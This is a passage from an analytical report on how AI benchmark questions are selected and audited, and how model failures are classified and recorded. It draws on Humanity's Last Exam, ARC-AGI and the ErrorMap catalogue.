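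The best-known example is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of expert knowledge. It includes only questions that the leading models of 2024 failed, and the best score on the full test was 8% in early 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. Most of that rise is probably real progress, but selecting questions that models failed lowered the initial score, and some of the remaining errors are in the answer key.

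### Viral posts and prize contests

Viral posts are the easiest source of questions that make models fail, and they can reveal kinds of failure that no researcher had thought to test. Kelly and colleagues started from such posts when they built their exam of easy questions. But a post doesn't show how many times the model answered correctly. Someone who asks a model 20 questions, each with a 5% chance of an error, has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of seeing at least one mistake they could post.

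Contests bring in more people. The hackathon that Google launched with Kelly and colleagues' exam runs until 15 December 2026. Rojas reports that the $50,000 in prizes is in Kaggle merchandise, not cash. Winning entries may shape later versions of the exam. For HLE, which Scale AI built with the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Scale AI lists $500,000 in awards: $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. It also lists the chance to be a co-author of the paper.

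Prizes for questions that models get wrong can also reward questions whose official answers are mistaken, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. The question's author may not know about the mistake. HLE's organizers later ran a second contest, a "bug bounty" for finding errors in the questions, which ended in March 2025.

### Writing questions against a live model

Before chatbots, researchers had already had people write questions while a model answered them. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used a task in which a model reads a short passage and decides whether a statement follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. Each writer received a passage and one of those three labels, and had to write a statement that fit the label but that the model would get wrong. The writer saw the model's answer at once and could try again. When the model got a statement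 wrong, other people checked that the writer's label was right. The researchers then trained a stronger model, partly on the new examples, and repeated the process, for three rounds in all.

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a permanent website, with tasks including answering questions and detecting hate speech. Its creators wanted to replace fixed tests, which models were mastering within a year or two, with tests that could get harder as models improved.

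The immediate feedback makes writers efficient, but it also leads them to target the habits of one particular model. Their questions may be much easier for a model with different weaknesses.

### Automated search

A model can also write the questions. In the CatAttack search, GPT-4o kept rewriting a mathematics problem until the target model, DeepSeek V3, got it wrong. Wu and colleagues used a similar loop to build SaliTrap, a benchmark of impossible tasks.

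This kind of automated search rewards any change to a question that makes the target model's answer differ from the expected one. The easiest way to do that is often to change the question's meaning, as happened in about 40% of CatAttack's apparent successes. Automated search therefore makes candidate questions easy to produce, but people still have to check them.

Testers may eventually be able to predict failures without running the model. AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition* describes a contest that Stanford University's AI Measurement Science group held from September to November 2026. Teams submitted code that estimates the probability that a given AI system answered a given question correctly. The organizers compare these estimates with unreleased records of the systems' answers, using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the estimate and the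 result. A team that estimates a 90% chance of success receives a penalty of 0.01 on that question if the system was right and 0.81 if it was wrong. A good predictor could pick likely failures from a large pool of questions, but it would probably be best at finding failures like those already on record.

### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

HLE combined live testing with filtering. Specialists submitted questions from the edge of their fields, and the submission site ran each one on several leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and versions of o1. A question with an exact answer went forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still go forward if one model got it right, because that model might have guessed.

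*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) reports more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question, about 13,000 of which produced questions that the models failed. Expert reviewers then assessed these questions, suggested improvements and helped the organizers choose the final set. The organizers also used models with web search to flag questions whose answers were easy to find online. According to Scale AI, people then checked the flagged questions, removed those whose answers were easy to find, and replaced some of them from a reserve pool. The finished test has 2,500 questions.

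Phan and colleagues describe the low scores as "partially by design", because they tried to remove every question the models could answer. GPT-4o, one of the models used to filter the questions, still got about 3% of the finished test right. The researchers attribute this to chance, because a model that failed a question during filtering may guess correctly the next time.

### How the selection rule changes the score

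Suppose a model errs at random on 5% of runs, whatever the question. A tester runs each question four times and keeps it if the model makes at least one error. The chance of four correct runs is 0.95^4, or 81.5%, so the tester keeps about 18.5% of the questions. Because the errors were random, the model still scores about 95% when the tester runs those questions again.

Suppose another model has the same average score on the original pool, but always fails the same 5% of questions and always answers the rest correctly. The tester keeps those 5%, and the model scores zero on them however often the tester repeats the test.

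Real models make both kinds of error. For example, a model might always fail 50 questions in a pool of 1,000 and have a 5% chance of an error on each of the other 950. The table shows how three selection rules would affect its score.

| The tester keeps a question if the model makes | Always-failed questions kept | Other questions kept | Score on a retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| any number of errors (no selection) | 50 | 950 | 90% |
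| at least one error in four runs | 50 | 176 | 74% |
| at least two errors in four runs | 50 | 13 | 20% |
| four errors in four runs | 50 | 0 | 0% |

The model is the same in every row. A low score on a filtered test may therefore mean only that the filter was strict.

The selection rules partly explain why the two question sets have given such different results. Kelly and colleagues accepted a question after only one error in 20 runs spread over five models. A question with a random 5% error rate would pass that test 64% of the time. HLE accepted a question only if nearly all its filter models failed it. HLE's questions are also much harder, which explains some of the difference.

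The same arithmetic applies to automated search, where every extra attempt gives the target another chance to make a random error. CatAttack reported a misleading version of 574 out of 1,618 problems, with up to 20 attempts at each. If the added text had no effect and the target made a random error on 2.2% of attempts, the search would have succeeded about as often. Some of these versions may well be misleading, but the success rate alone isn't enough to establish that.

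The remedy is to run the selected questions again before publishing them. In the example with one error in four runs, four more runs under the same rule would reduce the number of questions selected by chance from 176 to about 33 and keep all 50 persistent failures.

Some testers instead remove questions that every model gets right. Artificial Analysis did this in October 2026 with CritPt v2, a set of 70 research-level physics questions, dropping the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the remaining 40 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 45%. If both would also solve the 30 easier questions, their scores on the full set would be about 84% and 69%. The shorter test is cheaper to run and makes the models easier to tell apart, but it lowers both scores and widens the gap between them from about 15 percentage points to 27.

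### Why the filter models do worse

Filtering is also unfair to the models used to do it. Suppose models P and Q each always fail 50 of 1,000 questions, 25 of them shared, so both score 95% on the full pool. If a tester keeps only the questions that P fails, P scores 0% on the new test and Q scores 50%, because Q can answer half of them.

Using both models in the filter treats them alike but biases comparisons with a third model. A third model that is no better than P or Q, but has some different weaknesses, will probably score higher than either. A new model can therefore seem better than an old one when its weaknesses are only different. Only persistent errors cause this bias, because a model that failed a question by chance during filtering is as likely as any other to answer it correctly on a retest.

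Several of the models that scored poorly on HLE in early 2025 had been used to filter its questions. DeepSeek-R1, which had not, gives some idea of how much this mattered. It scored only about 9% on the text questions, so the questions were hard for strong models of the time in general. The later rise to 74.2% is far too large for the filter to explain.

Tool use and contamination may explain some of the difference between o1's and Claude Fable 5.2's scores on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Claude Fable 5.2 could use tools and o1 could not. HLE's questions have also been public for almost two years, so some may have been in Claude Fable 5.2's training data.

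### Why wrong answer keys collect among the survivors

A filter that keeps only the questions models get wrong will keep a sound question only if it is hard, but it is very likely to keep a question whose answer key is wrong. The better a model is, the more reliably it will give the true answer to such a question and be marked wrong.

This effect could be strong in HLE, where about 13,000 of 70,000 attempts, or 18.6%, stumped the models. If just 3% of the submissions had a wrong answer key and all of those got through, they would make up 3/18.6, or 16%, of the questions that survived. The filter alone would have increased the share of wrong keys more than fivefold.

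The expert review should have removed some of them, but checking a research-level answer can take hours, and HLE's instructions did not require reviewers to verify a full solution if that would take more than five minutes.

Filtering out the questions that models answer correctly leaves a larger share of faulty questions as models improve. If a perfect model took part in the filtering, every surviving question would be faulty. Easy questions can be faulty too. Kelly and colleagues had to discard almost half of the question families that had already passed their tests on models and people.

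### The audits of Humanity's Last Exam

In 2025 the research organization FutureHouse checked HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions with an AI system that searches the scientific literature, and human experts reviewed a sample of its verdicts. FutureHouse estimated that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the answers. HLE's organizers then had specialists review questions in biology, chemistry and health, and Phan and colleagues put the rate of expert disagreement in those subjects at about 18%. Neither figure is a simple error rate, because experts can disagree even when the answer key is correct.

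Official answers to physics questions can also be wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of how models reason in physics, selected 99 text questions that needed several steps of reasoning and an exact answer. The official answer was incorrect or physically impossible in 16 of them, or about 16%, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way.

The largest audit, Alibaba's *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), checked all 2,500 questions in two stages. In the first stage, outside experts judged the question, the final answer and the worked solution separately, while several AI models each attempted the question eight times. Internal experts weighed both kinds of evidence and approved 668 questions unchanged. In the second stage, two independent teams proposed repairs to faulty questions, and a final group chose or combined them to produce 1,143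 corrected questions. The auditors could not settle the remaining 689, mostly because the question left out an assumption or needed knowledge they lacked.

It would be wrong to conclude that only 668 questions, or 27%, were usable. Many of the 1,143 had a mistake only in the worked solution, which does not affect the marking. Zhai and colleagues ran models on the text questions before and after the corrections, five times each:

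| Model | All questions, before | All questions, after | Corrected questions, before | Corrected questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The last two columns cover only questions whose wording or final answer changed. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on these questions and 10 points overall, so they must make up about 26% of the test. The same calculation gives nearly the same figure for most of the other models.

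After the corrections, every model in the table did better on the repaired questions than on the test as a whole. DeepSeek V3.2, for instance, scored 47.5% on the repaired questions and 36.4% overall. We would expect this if many of these questions had got into HLE because their answer keys were wrong and not because they were especially hard.

The auditors' use of AI models may also help explain the large gains. The models flagged suspicious questions and suggested repairs, so some corrected answer keys may lean towards the answers that models tend to give. Experts made every final decision, which limits this risk. Some of the auditors develop Alibaba's Qwen models, which the team also tested, but those models gained no more than the others.

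An audit also involves judgement. One question was about a method of speeding up language models in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each token. The answer had to give the fraction of drafted tokens that would be accepted if both were the same model. The original key had "less than 1", on the grounds that hardware rounding makes the two calculations differ slightly. The auditors changed this to exactly 1, the theoretical answer, so the new key marks the original answer wrong even though it is arguably defensible.

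The corrections did not change the order of the models in the table, so HLE ranked the models more reliably than it measured how much they knew. As scores rise, errors in the answer key account for a larger share of the points a model loses. If 15% of the answers in the key are wrong and a model never matches one of them, the model can score at most 85%. Errors in the key would then account for 15 of the 25.8 points lost by a model that scores 74.2%.

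Some researchers now avoid the doubtful questions. *ODSA* (2026), a paper on making several models work together, samples its HLE questions only from the 668 that passed the audit unchanged.

### HLE-Diamond

HLE's makers have since issued a refined version, HLE-Diamond, with 500 questions that mainly test reasoning and 500 that mainly test knowledge. The models answer without tools and only once, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. These are the results from October 2026, from Artificial Analysis:

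| Model (max effort) | All questions | Reasoning | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68% | 78% | 58% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64% | 78% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | not given | not given |

With 1,000 questions and one run each, the margin of error is about plus or minus 3 points, so the difference between the first two models could be partly chance. The difference comes entirely from the knowledge questions, as the two models had the same score on reasoning. On this exam, which is meant to test the limits of expertise, both models scored lower on the half that depends on knowing obscure facts.

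The split into reasoning and knowledge may be more informative than HLE's original division by subject. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, analysed the answers of 29 models to the original test's multiple-choice text questions. A single general ability explained most of the pattern in the answers, while the subject labels explained only 3.5% of the variation in that pattern's main components. A model's separate scores for subjects such as chemistry and history are therefore a poor guide to its particular strengths. The analysis also suggests that these questions may not distinguish well between the strongest models.

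### Platinum benchmarks

Auditors of a hard test want to know how much of a low score comes from faulty questions rather than model failures. On a test that models have almost mastered, faulty questions can lead people to overlook real failures. If a model scores 95% and everyone assumes the other 5% comes from errors in the answer key, nobody checks whether the model got some of those questions wrong.

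*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, February 2025) examined 15 popular benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers ran a range of models on questions from each benchmark and inspected every question that any model got wrong. They corrected or removed questions with wrong answer keys or unclear wording, and called the cleaned sets "platinum benchmarks". A dependable model should score 100% on a platinum benchmark.

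Many of the supposed errors disappeared, but the leading models of early 2025 still made real mistakes on elementary word problems, and some of these mistakes followed patterns. When asked which of two events happened second, several models tended to name the first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded a division up for no reason, particularly when the correct result was a prime number or close to a prime. These patterns would have been very hard to notice among the faulty questions.

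The method would miss a wrong answer key if all the models matched it, perhaps because they had seen it in training, since the question would not have reached the inspectors. Developers have long since replaced the models that made these mistakes, so the lasting contribution is the procedure. Anyone with a test that models have nearly mastered can apply it by reading the few questions they still miss.

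### Are the questions easy for people?

A failure on an "easy" question is only interesting if people find the question easy, and testers often measure this less carefully than they measure the models. SimpleBench's human baseline, for example, comes from nine people. Some supposedly easy questions also trip up many people: more than a quarter of the 10,000 who answered the car wash question chose to walk, which is the wrong answer. Baselines are also hard to compare, because a human baseline may be the average person's score, the best person's score or the share of questions that at least one person in a group could solve.

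The last two definitions caused a dispute over ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles from the ARC Prize organization. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The leaderboard listed a human score of 100%. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post, points out that this meant that for every puzzle, at least two of the nine or ten people who typically tried it had solved at least part of it. No one person had scored 100%. The 98% listed for the older ARC-AGI-1 was one person's score.

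The post estimates the average person's score from a chart in ARC Prize's technical report. On average, about 4.8 people solved each of the 120 puzzles used to rank AI systems. The average person therefore solved 53% of the puzzles if nine people tried each one, or 48% if ten did. GPT-5.2 scored 52.9%, and a later update mentions a score of 85% for Google's Gemini Deep Think. The models had therefore passed the average participant while the leaderboard still showed people far ahead.

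The 100% human score resembles a model's pass@k, except that ARC Prize required two successes. Comparing it with one model's score favours people. Two successes also do not guarantee that a puzzle is easy. If only one person in nine can solve a puzzle, there is still a 26% chance that at least two of nine testers will.

The lower figure has its own weaknesses. Participants had 90 minutes and received $5 for each puzzle they solved, so their best strategy was to skip the difficult ones. Some puzzles may also have more than one reasonable answer. ARC Prize itself has published other averages, 75% in its technical report and 60% on its website, apparently for different sets of puzzles. The post's author acknowledges these uncertainties and invites corrections. The 100% figure is good evidence that people can solve the puzzles, but about 50% is a better estimate of how a typical participant did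 under those conditions.

Similar problems affect tests of language. An earlier study concluded that language models lag behind people in understanding short, simple statements. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026), a reanalysis from Princeton, argues that the earlier study overestimated the people and underestimated the models. Both people and the weaker models had most trouble with questions that invited a reasonable inference that the answer key did not allow. Llama-2-70B, an old model, had close to perfect accuracy when the researchers scored it by the probabilities it gave to the possible answers instead of by the text it wrote.

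In a 2025 preprint of the reanalysis, people who could not reread the statements answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 81% for GPT-4. The researchers consider answering without rereading closer to ordinary comprehension. But a language model has the whole text available while it answers, so letting people reread seems fairer, and the 73% probably understates what they can do.

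## How are failures classified and recorded?

A failure catalogue records inputs on which models fail and classifies each failure. Users keep informal lists, researchers survey published studies, and some teams have a model label thousands of wrong answers or read through reasoning traces. Catalogues often put the same mistake in different categories because some sort by the type of question, some by what is wrong with the answer, and some by the supposed cause, which is usually the least certain of the three.

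A catalogue entry is most useful later if someone else can repeat the test. Most informal lists include too little detail for that. Publishing the detail also makes it easier for developers to train models to avoid the failure.

### Lists kept by users

The simplest catalogue is a list of prompts that models have got wrong, such as *Misguided Attention*, a GitHub collection of altered riddles. Anyone can start such a list within hours of noticing a new kind of failure, and others can paste its prompts into the next model. Humanity's First Exam, from Google DeepMind, took some of its first prompts from such lists.

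These lists usually group questions that look alike, which helps readers find them, but the similarity is weak evidence that the failures have the same cause. Many entries start as a screenshot of a single reply, which often doesn't show the effort setting.

### A grid of reasoning types and failure types

A literature survey starts from published experiments. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, sort such experiments on two axes, and they keep a public list of the papers on GitHub. One axis is the type of reasoning:

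- Informal reasoning covers the intuitive judgements of everyday and social life.
- Formal reasoning follows explicit rules, as in logic, mathematics and code.
- Embodied reasoning deals with space, objects and physical laws.

The other axis is the type of failure. A fundamental failure comes from how the model is built or trained and affects many kinds of task. An application-specific failure is poor performance in one area where people expect competence. A robustness failure occurs when a model seems to do well but its answers change after a small edit to the question.

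The table gives an example for each combination.

| | Fundamental | Application-specific | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Informal** | Earlier information interferes with recall of a newer update | Misjudging what another person believes | Moral judgements change when the question is reworded |
| **Formal** | Miscounting | Errors in mathematical word problems | Answers change when multiple-choice options are reordered |
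| **Embodied** | Not knowing which objects are heavy or soft | Errors in physics problems | Unstable results when looking for something odd in a picture |

Many failures belong in more than one column. Song and colleagues describe cognitive biases as fundamental failures that also appear as robustness problems, and say much the same of several application-specific failures. The columns overlap because "fundamental" refers mainly to a failure's cause, "application-specific" to how widely it occurs, and "robustness" to what happens when someone edits the question.

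The rows also overlap. The survey defines embodied reasoning as depending on physical interaction and real-time feedback, yet it includes text-only questions about everyday objects in that category. It classifies counting letters as formal reasoning but counting objects in a picture as embodied reasoning.

The "fundamental" label can also go out of date, because a weakness that comes from training can matter much less once a model reasons before answering. One of the survey's examples is the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to infer "B is A". The survey attributes this to training that predicts text in only one direction. But in the Google Research study of stored facts, reasoning before answering removed most of GPT-5's disadvantage on reversed questions.

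### The "Periodic Table" survey

*The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, June 2026) surveys more than 300 papers in nine broad areas, including mathematics, common sense, code and tool use. Its "periodic table" is a six-by-six grid of methods for getting models to reason, so it classifies techniques rather than failures.

Failures appear in a separate list that applies across all nine areas:

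- made-up reasoning
- errors that creep into long chains of steps
- explanations that don't support the answer
- a weak grasp of cause and effect
- poor results on unfamiliar kinds of data
- contamination
- unreliable checking of the model's own work.

Contamination doesn't belong with the others, because it is a fault in a test and usually raises a model's score. Anand and colleagues list it because they are also concerned with whether reported progress is real. They point out that a gain may come from a better prompt, a search tool or a quirk of the benchmark rather than from better reasoning in general. Their list is more useful than Song and colleagues' grid for judging a claimed improvement, but less useful for finding research on a particular failure.

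Both surveys depend on what researchers have chosen to study. Anand and colleagues exclude blog posts with few citations and accept preprints only if they meet conditions such as being widely cited or covering very recent developments, so a failure that users noticed last week is unlikely to appear. Their yearly counts, which include 27 papers on mathematics and ten on common sense, measure how much attention researchers give each topic, not how often models fail.

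### ErrorMap: from a wrong answer to a category

A third approach is to start from the wrong answers themselves and let a model work out the categories. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, describe both a method for doing this (ErrorMap) and the catalogue they built with it (ErrorAtlas). The method uses an "analyst" model, in this case OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and has five steps:

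1. The analyst receives a question, the wrong reply, any reference answer and up to three correct replies from other models.
2. It lists what a correct solution needs and checks the wrong reply against each item, quoting evidence.
3. It identifies the first major error, summarizes it and gives it a short label in its own words.
4. It reads the labels in batches of up to 500, proposes at most 25 categories, revises them after each batch and reviews the final list.
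5. It assigns each label to one category. It can then repeat steps 4 and 5 within a category to create subcategories.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues illustrate the category Missing Required Element with an answer from Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The model had to find all positive whole numbers a, b and c for which a³ + b³ + c³ = 2001. The three solutions are the orderings of 10, 10 and 1. The model found all three but gave only one as its final answer, which the analyst labelled "Incomplete solution set".

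The same reply could also have been classified as Incomplete Reasoning, because the model had tried 12, 11 and 10 as the largest of the three numbers but not 9, the only other possibility. This omission came before the error the analyst chose, but it did not affect the answer, since 9 leads to no solution. The analyst's choice is therefore defensible, but the example shows how much the classification depends on which error the analyst considers major.

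In another example of merging, a model explained how John of Brienne became King of Jerusalem without mentioning his marriage to Queen Maria. The analyst labelled this "Missing Historical Basis". The label was merged into the narrow group Background Context Omission, then into Missing Contextual Details, and finally into Missing Required Element, which also includes the unfinished equation.

### ErrorAtlas: the categories and their frequencies

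To build ErrorAtlas, the researchers applied the method to 83 models and 35 datasets covering mathematics, science, medicine, tables, programming and the use of software tools. They sampled about a tenth of each model's failures on each dataset, for a total of 7,049 wrong answers. The result was 17 categories:

| Category | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Missing required element | 15.6% |
| Specification misinterpretation (misunderstanding what the task requires) | 11.5% |
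| Logical reasoning error | 9.1% |
| Incorrect identification of an object or concept | 9.0% |
| Computation error | 8.5% |
| Output formatting error | 7.7% |
| Irrelevant or extraneous content | 7.1% |
| Factual error | 5.7% |
| Incomplete reasoning | 5.0% |
| Counting or enumeration error | 4.7% |
| Answer selection error (such as picking the wrong option) | 4.4% |
| Naming or symbol error | 3.2% |
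| Tool or API usage error | 2.8% |
| Unit conversion error | 1.8% |
| Inappropriate refusal | 1.4% |
| False positive detection (reporting an error that isn't there) | 1.0% |
| Error detection failure (missing an error that is there) | 0.7% |

The remaining 1% fit no category or were too hard to analyse. The paper also lists the categories, supposedly in order of frequency, but the list starts with logical reasoning errors, which conflicts with these figures.

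The shares depend heavily on the choice of datasets. On three demanding tests of knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Omni-MATH), logical errors made up 35% of the total and missing elements only 8%. The models, which include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, are also old, so the table does not show how the leading models of late 2026 fail.

Some of the recorded omissions are debatable. When someone asked what the drug Tasmar contains, GPT-4o named its active ingredient, tolcapone, and explained what it treats. The reference answer also listed 13 inactive ingredients, so the analyst recorded an omission. A person with an allergy might need that list, but many people asking the question would be satisfied without it.

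### How reliable are the labels?

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues checked the labels mainly with a second model, Qwen2.5-72B, which accepted about 91% of the analyst's explanations. In another test, they gave it an error with its assigned category and a randomly selected category, and it chose the assigned one 92% of the time.

The second test was fairly easy because guessing would be right half the time and a random alternative is often obviously wrong. It is much easier to tell a missing element from a unit conversion error than from incomplete reasoning, and the latter distinction is the kind that matters in the equation example.

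The labels were less stable when the researchers reworded the analyst's instructions. They compared the old and new labels for 100 errors by hand. In 45% of cases, both labels had the same basic idea, but one covered only part of the other. In another 30%, one label was more specific. In the remaining 25%, the labels described different errors. Merging labels into broad categories should hide many smaller differences, but not all of the disagreements about what went wrong.

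The set of categories was more stable than the individual labels. The researchers found 88% of the original categories again when they used a larger sample and new instructions, but only 52% when they used a smaller sample and a smaller model. That 52% included eight of the ten most common categories.

The closest thing to a human check on ErrorMap was a comparison with the MMLU-Pro paper's earlier manual classification of GPT-4o's errors. The two distributions were similar, which is encouraging, but the methods could still disagree about many individual answers.

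ErrorMap also largely assumes that the original marking is correct. The analyst can report that it found no error, but it is told that the reply "was labeled incorrect", which may make it more likely to find one. If the answer key is wrong, ErrorMap could attribute a plausible error to a correct reply. Audited answer keys therefore matter even more for this kind of catalogue than for an ordinary score.

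### Reading traces in ARC-AGI-3

A final answer often doesn't show where a model went wrong. ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small games, gives much more information because its maker, the ARC Prize organization, records every move. Players receive no instructions, so they have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with a human baseline.

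On 1 May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported what its staff had learned from 160 recordings. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18%. The staff wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had coding assistants compare the models' reasoning with it, looked for patterns across games and checked the findings by hand. They identified three kinds of failure:

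- **A correct observation but a wrong overall theory.** In the game cd82, Opus noticed by its fourth step that one action rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured or dipped paint. It never combined these into a plan to rotate the container and then dip it to copy the target picture.
- **A false analogy with a familiar game.** GPT-5.5 treated the game ls20, which involves combinations of keys, as if it were Breakout.
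- **Winning a level without understanding it.** Opus completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The next level required pushing and matching shapes, and Opus never recovered.

The analysis also found that Opus tended to commit to a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 considered many theories, including correct ones, without settling on any. An average score would not show this difference. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the standard test, so ARC Prize used a separate mode that prompted it to describe its thinking. Some of its apparent indecision may have come from that prompt. The analysis calls the first kind of failure the most common but gives no counts.

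### A second explanation for the same failures

Another possible cause emerged in July. The official harness for ARC-AGI-3, the software that connects a model to the test, discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some short notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. These details come from *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

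OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports results from a harness that kept the model's reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. No leading model had got past the first level of the game cd82 on the official leaderboard, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the new harness.

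A model that can't see its earlier reasoning will have trouble building on it, so lost memory may explain some of what looked like poor theorizing in May. But OpenAI tested a newer model, and nobody knows how much the same change would have helped Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

ARC Prize's explanation may be partly right too. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a harness that makes a model write the rules of each game as a program, test it against what has happened so far and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together scored 99% on the public games this way. Fable 5 retried any game where Opus scored below 80, and the better result counted, which raised the score. Still, a procedure for turning observations into tested rules supplied much of what the models had seemed to lack in May.

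Newer models have made the May findings largely out of date. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2% with the standard harness by December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with one that preserved its reasoning.

### The car wash answer under each scheme

How the recommendation to walk to the car wash is classified depends heavily on the scheme. The table lists the most likely categories for it, judging by each scheme's definitions.

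| Scheme | Likely category | Basis for sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-constraint benchmark (Li, Zhang and colleagues) | Presence constraint | The question |
| Song and colleagues | Embodied or informal, and fundamental | The question and a supposed cause |
| Anand and colleagues | Common sense, with a weak grasp of cause and effect | The question and a supposed cause |
| Ashury-Tahan and colleagues | Specification misinterpretation or logical reasoning error | What is wrong with the reply |
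| ARC Prize | Wrong overall theory or false analogy | A supposed cause, inferred from the trace |

Even within one scheme, it is unclear which category the answer belongs in. In the survey by Song and colleagues, it would count as an embodied failure if the model didn't understand where the car had to be, and as an informal one if the model understood this but couldn't suppress its habit of recommending a walk for short distances. The reply alone doesn't show which happened.

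ErrorMap could give different labels to two replies that both recommend walking. A reply that never mentions the car probably misinterprets the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's reply, which mentioned that the car might have to be there but still recommended walking, looks more like a logical error. If a model answered only "walk", the analyst would have no reasoning to examine.

The choice of scheme also affects which failures are grouped together. Suppose a model recommends driving 50 metres to buy a gift card at the car wash. Sorting by question puts this failure with the original mistake, because the two questions are almost identical. Sorting by symptom separates them, because this time the model applied a constraint needlessly instead of missing one. Sorting by cause might put them back together if both came from a failure to consider what the errand requires, though that shared cause is a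 guess.

Sorting failures by question type, symptom or cause serves different purposes. A tester who wants to write more questions like the car wash one needs the question type. Someone building a product needs the symptom, so that software or a person can check replies for it. A developer trying to repair the model needs the cause. Identifying the wrong cause can lead to the wrong repair, such as training the model to form better theories when the harness was deleting its reasoning.

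The best way to test a supposed cause is to change it while keeping everything else fixed. OpenAI's comparison did this fairly well by running one model on the same games with different harnesses, but it changed two settings at once. Varying the distance to the car wash was a similar test. Without such an experiment, a catalogue should record the cause as a conjecture, separately from what the model did.

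### What to record in an entry

Someone who finds an old entry will usually want to know whether a current model still fails. The table lists the details they need to check this, with a reason for each.

| Detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact prompt, including any pictures and hidden instructions | A new wording can turn a right answer into a wrong one |
| Model version and date | A product name can stay the same while the model behind it changes |
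| Effort setting, tools and harness | GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score depended heavily on the harness |
| Number of runs and number of failures | A single wrong reply may be a rare slip |
| Answer key, with reasons and marking instructions | The key may be wrong, or a grader may reject correct replies |
| Human baseline | More than a quarter of people also chose to walk to the car wash |
| Control version that the model should pass | A model may get the original right only because it is always cautious |

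The control for the car wash question is the trip to buy a gift card. The control for an altered riddle could be the original riddle, to check that the model can handle that type of problem. A model that fails both versions has a different weakness from one that fails only the altered version.

The full replies are also worth keeping, because categories change and later researchers can't reclassify a reply if only its label was saved.

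ARC-AGI-3 results show why the settings need so much detail. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives headline scores from September 2026 of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves reasoning. Those scores used different effort settings, and at maximum effort the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* labels each result with its harness, so readers can at least avoid accidentally comparing scores from different harnesses.

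The set of questions matters too. On the same public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score improved about threefold in OpenAI's harness. The Decoder's comparison makes the improvement look almost fivefold because it contrasts the model's 38.3% in that harness with its official 7.8%, which was for a different, partly private set of games.

Published results can also change. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after Astra's launch. A dated copy of the results would let later readers see which figures an entry relied on.

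The number of runs matters most when someone wants to declare a failure fixed. If a model fails a question with probability p on each run, its chance of passing n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

| Correct runs, with no failures | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
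| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

One correct reply is therefore almost no evidence that a developer has fixed a problem. Ten correct replies are enough to show that a failure that used to happen every time now happens less often, but not that it has stopped.

### Public and private entries

Publishing a failure encourages developers to fix it. The published question may end up in training data, but even a genuine fix makes the entry less useful for finding out what current models get wrong.

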